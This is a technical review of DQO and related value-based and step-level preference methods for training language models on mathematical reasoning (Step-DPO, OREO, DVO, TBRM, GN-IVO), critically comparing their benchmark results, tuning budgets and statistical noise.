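On AIME 2024, DQO leads by 2.22 points, which is two thirds of a problem, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) shows that scores on this exam vary by up to 15% between seeds when a model takes it once. Liu and colleagues must have averaged over several attempts, because a single attempt at 30 problems cannot produce a score of 25.33%. Averaging reduces the variation, but *Consensus as Privileged Context* averaged 32 answers to each AIME problem and still found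 standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points for unchanged models. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.7 points, so a lead of 2.22 is weak evidence that DQO is better. It is even weaker evidence about other exams, because 30 problems are a small sample of possible competition problems.

DQO's gains over the starting models are much larger than all of this noise, at nearly 25 points on GSM8K with Gemma and nearly 16 on MATH with Qwen2.5. With Gemma, its lead over simple imitation is also larger than the noise. In the first version, SFT and rejection sampling both scored below 54% on GSM8K, about ten points behind DQO.

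With Qwen2.5 on MATH, DQO scores 6.06 points higher than DPO, more than sampling or training noise of the sizes above would explain. The cause is less certain. DPO scored 3.24 points below rejection sampling there, although DPO clearly beat rejection sampling on GSM8K with Gemma. Perhaps DPO works poorly on long solutions, as Liu and colleagues would predict, but its settings may also have been a poor fit for this model.

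### Tuning and computing time

The researchers searched 30 combinations of hyperparameters each for DRO and DQO, but only six for DPO. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as $\beta$ and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. A wider search is more likely to find a good setting, but also more likely to find one that scores well by chance. Suppose every combination were equally good, and the choice depended on scores with independent noise of 1.3 points. The best score of 30 would then be about one point higher on average than the best of six, which is roughly DQO's lead over DPO on GSM8K with Gemma. The real effect is probably smaller, because some combinations are clearly bad and can be ruled out early.

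In the first version, Liu and colleagues chose the lowest of the three learning rates they tried for DPO, so a still lower one might have done better. They always tested DPO after one pass through its data, but for DRO and DQO they picked the best checkpoint on the training curve. They reused DPO's settings for KTO without a separate search, which may be why KTO scored below rejection sampling with Gemma. None of this favours DQO over DRO, so the comparison between those two is fairer, but the leads with Gemma in that comparison are within the noise.

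DQO takes the longest to train. On eight A100 GPUs, a run with Gemma or Qwen2 took 4 hours for DPO, 6 for DRO and 8 for DQO. DRO and DQO train a value network as well as the policy, and they use all the stored responses. If every run in the searches had finished, tuning DQO would have taken ten times as much computing time as tuning DPO. With equal computing time, DPO could have had a wider search or more than 12 pairs per problem, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether either change would let DPO match DQO.

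### Process scores for failed solutions

The experiments so far reward only the final answer. To test DQO with process rewards, Liu and colleagues created their own scores for Gemma's responses. For each incorrect response of $n$ segments, they removed segments from the end, one at a time, until at least one of 20 completions from the remaining prefix reached the right answer. They counted that prefix as sound and gave each of its segments a reward of $1/n$, which they combined with the reward for the final answer. In correct responses, every segment received the process reward.

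For example, a failed response of nine segments whose first four form the longest sound prefix now earns 4/9 in total instead of 0. One that goes wrong only in its last segment can earn 8/9. As well as showing where a solution went wrong, these scores give some wrong answers a higher total reward than others. Since the optimal policy depends on total reward, this changes what the model is trained towards. Correct responses still earn the highest total.

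One success in 20 is a lenient standard. If a prefix contains a mistake but the model recovers from it 5% of the time, the prefix still has a 64% chance of counting as sound. On hard problems, the test can also reject correct prefixes, since one from which the model succeeds only 2% of the time fails two times out of three.

Process scores improved accuracy with greedy decoding only slightly, by 1.13 points on GSM8K and 0.64 on MATH in the first version, and by 0.53 and 0.32 in the revision. GSM8K accuracy with process scores is 65.04% in both versions, so the gain there halved only because DQO without them had improved. All four gains are smaller than or about equal to the standard error of a single score.

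They also took a lot of compute. By the first version's counts, about 230,000 of Gemma's 300,000 stored responses had failed. Each failure needed at least 20 completions, or more than 4.6 million in all, though many would have been much shorter than a full solution.

The gains may be small because the value network had already learned some of the information in the process scores. Liu and colleagues tracked the network's estimates during training without process rewards and found that they correlated increasingly with the process scores. The gains may also be small because the scores are lenient.

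Liu and colleagues compared only DQO with and without process scores, so even a larger gain would not have shown that DQO benefits from knowing where in a solution the rewards fall. The total of the scores already distinguishes a solution that failed at the last step from one that failed at the first, and DRO can use that total. Testing the advantage they claim for token-level training would require running DRO on the summed scores.

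## Step-level DPO and later value-based methods

DQO estimates which parts of a solution mattered by training a value network on final answers. Step-level versions of DPO, which first appeared a few months earlier, instead compare two attempts at the same step. Later methods mostly keep DQO's equation but take the values from another source or remove the value network.

### Comparing two versions of one step

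Most wrong solutions start correctly. When ordinary DPO rejects one, it can lower the probability of the correct opening too. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, therefore treat the correct opening as part of the prompt and compare only the next step. If $s$ is the prompt plus the correct steps so far, $u^w$ a good next step and $u^l$ the faulty one, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^w|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^w|s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u^l|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^l|s)}\Big).$$

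Step-DPO uses DPO's loss with a longer prompt and shorter responses. The value of the shared prefix cancels, just as the value of the prompt does in DPO, so Step-DPO needs no value network. Every token within the step still gets equal weight.

One published pair comes from the problem of finding the smallest positive $x$ with $x+4609\equiv2104\pmod{12}$. Three correct steps reduce this to $x\equiv-2505$. The rejected fourth step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The preferred fourth step divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to reach the correct answer, 3.

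To build such pairs, Lai and colleagues had the model write solutions in numbered steps and kept those with wrong answers. A person or GPT-4 then found the first error in each. The model wrote several continuations from the steps before that error, and the first step of one that reached the right answer became the preferred step. The model's own corrections worked slightly better than GPT-4's, giving a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model 55.8% accuracy on MATH rather than 55.1%.

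Lai and colleagues also compared DPO and Step-DPO, using 5,000 training examples for each. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% before this training, 55.0% after DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%, in the same order. Step-DPO's lead over DPO is less than one standard error for the smaller model and less than two for the larger, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

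Comparing steps has some theoretical support. *GPO* (2025) considers pairs of steps ranked by advantage, which is how much better a step is than the reference policy's average from the same prefix. It proves that step-wise DPO on such pairs has the same optimal policy as a form of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to steps with a higher advantage. But a single pair records only which step was better, not by how much.

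The main practical difficulty with Step-DPO is finding the errors, and several variants try to avoid it. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search. The model writes several candidates for each next step, forming a tree of partial solutions. The search scores finished solutions and averages the scores back along the branches to estimate each step's value. Of two steps from the same prefix, the one with the higher value becomes the preferred one. The method, SVPO, also adds a small value head to the language model, trains the head to rank the better step higher, and uses it to choose among steps when solving new problems.

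*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) repeats the tree search and DPO training in rounds, so the preference pairs come from a recent policy. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one, and they train a model to score every step. In Step-Controlled DPO, described in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model generates faulty continuations from chosen steps, so the location of the error is known in advance.

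| | Step-DPO | SVPO | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two versions of a step | Two versions of a step | Single scored responses |
| What locates errors | A person or GPT-4 | Tree search | A value network |
| Main extra cost | Checking steps | Generating search trees | Training a second model |
| Extra network | None | One-layer value head | Value network |

Liu and colleagues mention these pair-based methods but did not test DQO against them. Step-DPO's labels are more precise where they are available. In the baseball-card solution, Step-DPO would penalize only the false equation, whereas DQO with $\lambda=1$ also penalizes three of the four correct segments almost as heavily. However, Step-DPO cannot form a pair if no continuation reaches the right answer, while DQO can still use the failed response.

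### OREO

Two months after DQO, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, presented OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization), which is nearly the same algorithm. They derived it from Path Consistency Learning instead of soft actor-critic. With $R_h$ for the reward still to come, $T$ for the number of tokens and a bar for frozen log-ratios, the two losses are

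$$L_V=\frac1T\sum_h\Big(V_\phi(s_h)-R_h+\beta\sum_{j\ge h}\ell_j\Big)^2,$$

$$L_\pi=\frac1T\sum_h\Big(V_\phi(s_h)-R_h+\beta\,\ell_h+\beta\sum_{j>h}\bar\ell_j\Big)^2+\alpha L_{\text{KL}}.$$

Wang and colleagues note that a special case of OREO matches a special case of DQO, but the two methods overlap more than this suggests. With $\lambda=1$, the setting that worked best for DQO, the errors inside the brackets are identical in the two methods. OREO therefore has the same difficulty as DQO in separating a false step from the correct steps before it.

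The main differences are that OREO has no importance weights and adds the term $L_{\text{KL}}$. This term measures how far the policy's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved from the reference policy's, averaged over the stored prefixes. The squared errors involve only the tokens in the stored responses, so they only weakly constrain the probabilities of other tokens. The KL term limits changes to those probabilities too, so it may partly replace DQO's importance weights, although it also pulls the policy slightly away from the optimum of the original objective.

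Wang and colleagues tested OREO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. They also tested DQO on the smaller model, using their own implementation because Liu and colleagues had not released their code. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
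| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| DQO (re-implemented) | 75.1 | 49.4 | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

In this test, DQO showed no clear advantage over much simpler methods. It beat DPO by 0.2 points on MATH and trailed rejection sampling by 0.9. Liu and colleagues had reported that DQO beat DPO by 6.06 points on MATH with a larger model from the same Qwen family.

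OREO beats DQO by 3.1 points on MATH and 2.2 points on GSM8K. Counting only sampling noise, those leads are about three standard errors and a little over one, respectively. But Wang and colleagues had an interest in OREO doing well, and they list training settings for every method in the table except DQO. If they ran DQO with $\lambda=1$, the gap must come from the KL term, the importance weights, the other settings or chance, because the core of the two losses is the same.

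They also tried OREO with larger units of action. A response-level version, which is essentially DRO's policy loss plus the KL term, was less accurate than the token-level version. A version that treated each reasoning step as one action did about as well as the token-level one, and slightly better on GSM8K. These results are cleaner evidence for training on parts of a response than DQO's comparison with DRO, which importance weights complicate. They also suggest that the gain doesn't require token-level actions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the value network's estimates are too noisy at individual tokens.

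### What the value network adds

If the soft Bellman equation held exactly, the policy's log-ratios would contain the same information about each step as the value network. Wang and colleagues looked at two problems where the two differed. In one, a solution contains the false step "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80". The value network's estimate falls from 0.816 to 0.385 across this step, while the log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, fall much less. In the other, harder problem, the value network favours the correct next step and the log-ratios favour a wrong one.

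They suggest that this happens because the policy computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens from a single internal vector, while the value network can process the text with the new token included. The Betty case may have a simpler explanation. OREO uses $\beta=0.03$, so to match a drop of 0.431, the policy would have to make the step more than a million times less likely (a log-ratio of about −14). One pass through the data is unlikely to change the policy that much.

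The value network can also guide the model while it solves a new problem. In step-level beam search, the model keeps $B$ partial solutions, writes $B$ possible next steps for each, and retains the $B$ results with the highest estimated values. With $B=7$, OREO's accuracy showed a relative improvement over greedy decoding of 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. If greedy accuracy on the subset was close to that on the full test, both gains are around nine percentage points, several times OREO's lead over the best baseline without the search. The model has to write up to 49 candidate steps for each step of the finished solution.

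OREO also outperformed DPO outside mathematics. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it completed 79.1% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 69.4% for DPO. There were only 134 such tasks, so the difference is 13 tasks.

### Estimating the values first

DQO and OREO train the policy while the value network is still learning. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, estimate the values beforehand and hold them fixed. Their loss for a reasoning step $u$ that leads from prefix $s$ to prefix $s'$ is

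$$L=\tfrac12\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u|s)}-\big[r(s,u)+\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)\big]\Big)^2.$$

Apart from the factor of one half, this is DQO's basic one-step loss with a whole reasoning step as the action. The policy learns directly from the change in value across each step, which is the information that DQO loses when $\lambda=1$. One-step targets are risky in DQO because the value network makes errors. Zhang and colleagues reduce that risk by estimating values from a tree search of up to 80 iterations per problem, which gave better results than a separately trained value model. Accuracy fell noticeably when they cut the number of search iterations, so the method depends on good value estimates.

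This method, DVO, beat step-level DPO on every model they tried:

| Starting model | GSM8K, step-level DPO | GSM8K, DVO | MATH, step-level DPO | MATH, DVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 82.0 | 85.2 | 45.7 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.6 | 80.6 | 23.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.7 | 90.7 | 36.7 | 40.3 |

These leads are about two to four standard errors, counting only sampling noise. All the methods used the same search trees in the first round, so the comparison tests the losses, not the GPT-4 labels that Lai and colleagues used. The results suggest that the size of a change in value is useful information that preference labels leave out. Zhang and colleagues did not test DQO or OREO, and their tree search generates much more text per problem than DQO's 20 responses, so we can't tell which method works better with the same computing time.

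Direct Advantage-Based Policy Optimization (DAPO) also trains its critic (another name for a value network) separately from the policy. An unrelated ByteDance algorithm that modifies GRPO is also called DAPO.

### Removing the value network

The method in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, TBRM, goes back to a single squared error for the whole response:

$$L=\Big(V_\theta(x)-\frac{R}{\beta}+\sum_h\ell_h\Big)^2,\qquad V_\theta(x)=\log\sum_a e^{\text{logit}_\theta(x,a)}.$$

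Up to a constant factor, this is DRO's loss, except that the estimated value of the prompt comes from the language model's own logits. TBRM stores this estimate in the additive constant of the logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities. TBRM therefore needs no second network, and it also uses no importance weights.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and four responses per prompt, TBRM averaged 1.3 points more than GRPO across six mathematics tests. With one response per prompt, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO. The TBRM paper wrongly classes DQO and OREO as methods that cannot learn from a single reward for the whole response, though both did so in their main experiments. It reports no results for either method.

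TBRM is also proven to learn from data that another policy produced. The error bound depends on how much the two policies differ in their probability of reaching each state-action pair, not directly on the ratio of their probabilities for whole responses, which can grow exponentially with length. This distinction makes little difference in ordinary text generation, because each prefix has only one possible history, so the mismatch at the last token is already the mismatch for the whole response. Old data can therefore still be a serious problem for long solutions, and the experiments avoided this by sampling new responses for every batch.

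Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, criticize DQO and OREO directly. They argue that the value network takes extra memory, complicates training and is hard to make accurate over long solutions. Their method, GN-IVO, samples a group of $K$ responses to each prompt and cuts them all off at the same randomly chosen step. For the $i$th prefix, let $\rho_i$ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The loss is

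$$L=-\sum_i w_i\log\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j\rho_j},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}}.$$

Training raises the relative probability of prefixes whose full responses scored well. The prompt's value is the same for the whole group, so it cancels, as it does between the two responses in DPO.

Choi and colleagues prove that a version of this objective recovers the correct values up to a constant. The proof uses unnormalized weights $e^{R_i/\beta}$, but the experiments divide them by their sum for stability, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover the method they ran. GN-IVO also evaluates each prefix by the outcome of the one response it came from, so, like DQO with $\lambda=1$, it has to average over many responses to learn that a correct step in a failed solution was correct.

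### How OREO did against DRO and GRPO

Choi and colleagues ran OREO alongside other methods, which gives some independent evidence about value networks. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with greedy decoding:

| Method | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 23.0 | 6.6 |
| DRO | 55.0 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
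| OREO | 55.0 | 31.6 | 38.5 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 26.6 | 6.6 |
| GN-IVO | 62.5 | 31.6 | 39.8 | 30.0 | 13.3 |

OREO solved five problems on AIME 2024, compared with seven for DRO, eight for GRPO and nine for GN-IVO, but the exam has only 30 problems. This was also the only one of ten comparisons between OREO and DRO, across five tests and two models, in which OREO did worse. It did better in five and tied in four. These mathematics results therefore give no good reason to think that OREO's additional value estimates did harm, although they don't show much benefit either.

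DRO scored higher than OREO on all three text-generation tasks (helpful answers, summaries and prompts for image generators) with both models tested. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average reward for helpful answers was 1.17 for DRO and 0.72 for OREO. OREO's value network had to estimate a value for every token in these tasks, but only for every reasoning step in mathematics. Choi and colleagues attribute OREO's lower scores to the difficulty of training such a network accurately. DQO would face the same difficulty, but they did not test it, and OREO lacks DQO's importance weights.

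The comparison with GRPO and GN-IVO is also uneven. Both learned from a group of responses to each prompt, while DRO learned from only one. OREO is a sequential extension of DRO, so it probably also learned from one response per prompt. Part of the group methods' advantage may therefore come from having more data per prompt. Because every method trained on newly sampled responses, the experiment doesn't measure how well any of them learns from a fixed dataset, which is what DQO and OREO were designed for.

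### Offline training and fresh responses

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* reports that policy-based methods such as PPO and GRPO, which adjust the policy directly instead of fitting it to a value equation, dominated the training of reasoning models in 2025. It suggests that researchers avoided value-based methods because training large models on their own changing estimates tends to be unstable. One original reason for a value network was to estimate how hard each prompt is. GRPO needs no trained estimate of this because it compares each response with the average of a new group of responses to the same prompt.

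The later value-based methods have also moved towards fresh data. TBRM and GN-IVO can in principle learn from old responses, but in experiments they used new ones sampled throughout training. DVO used new search trees in each of its three rounds. Even OREO improved when Wang and colleagues used the updated model to generate a new dataset, and it was still improving in the third round, when rejection sampling had begun to level off. These results suggest that training on a single fixed dataset limits accuracy, but they do not show whether the gain from fresh data justifies the extra sampling.

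Choi and colleagues consider GN-IVO better suited to online training because few stored datasets contain several responses to each prompt. DQO's dataset is an exception, with 20 responses to each problem. Training DQO, OREO, GN-IVO and an offline form of TBRM on those responses would separate the effect of the loss from that of fresh data.
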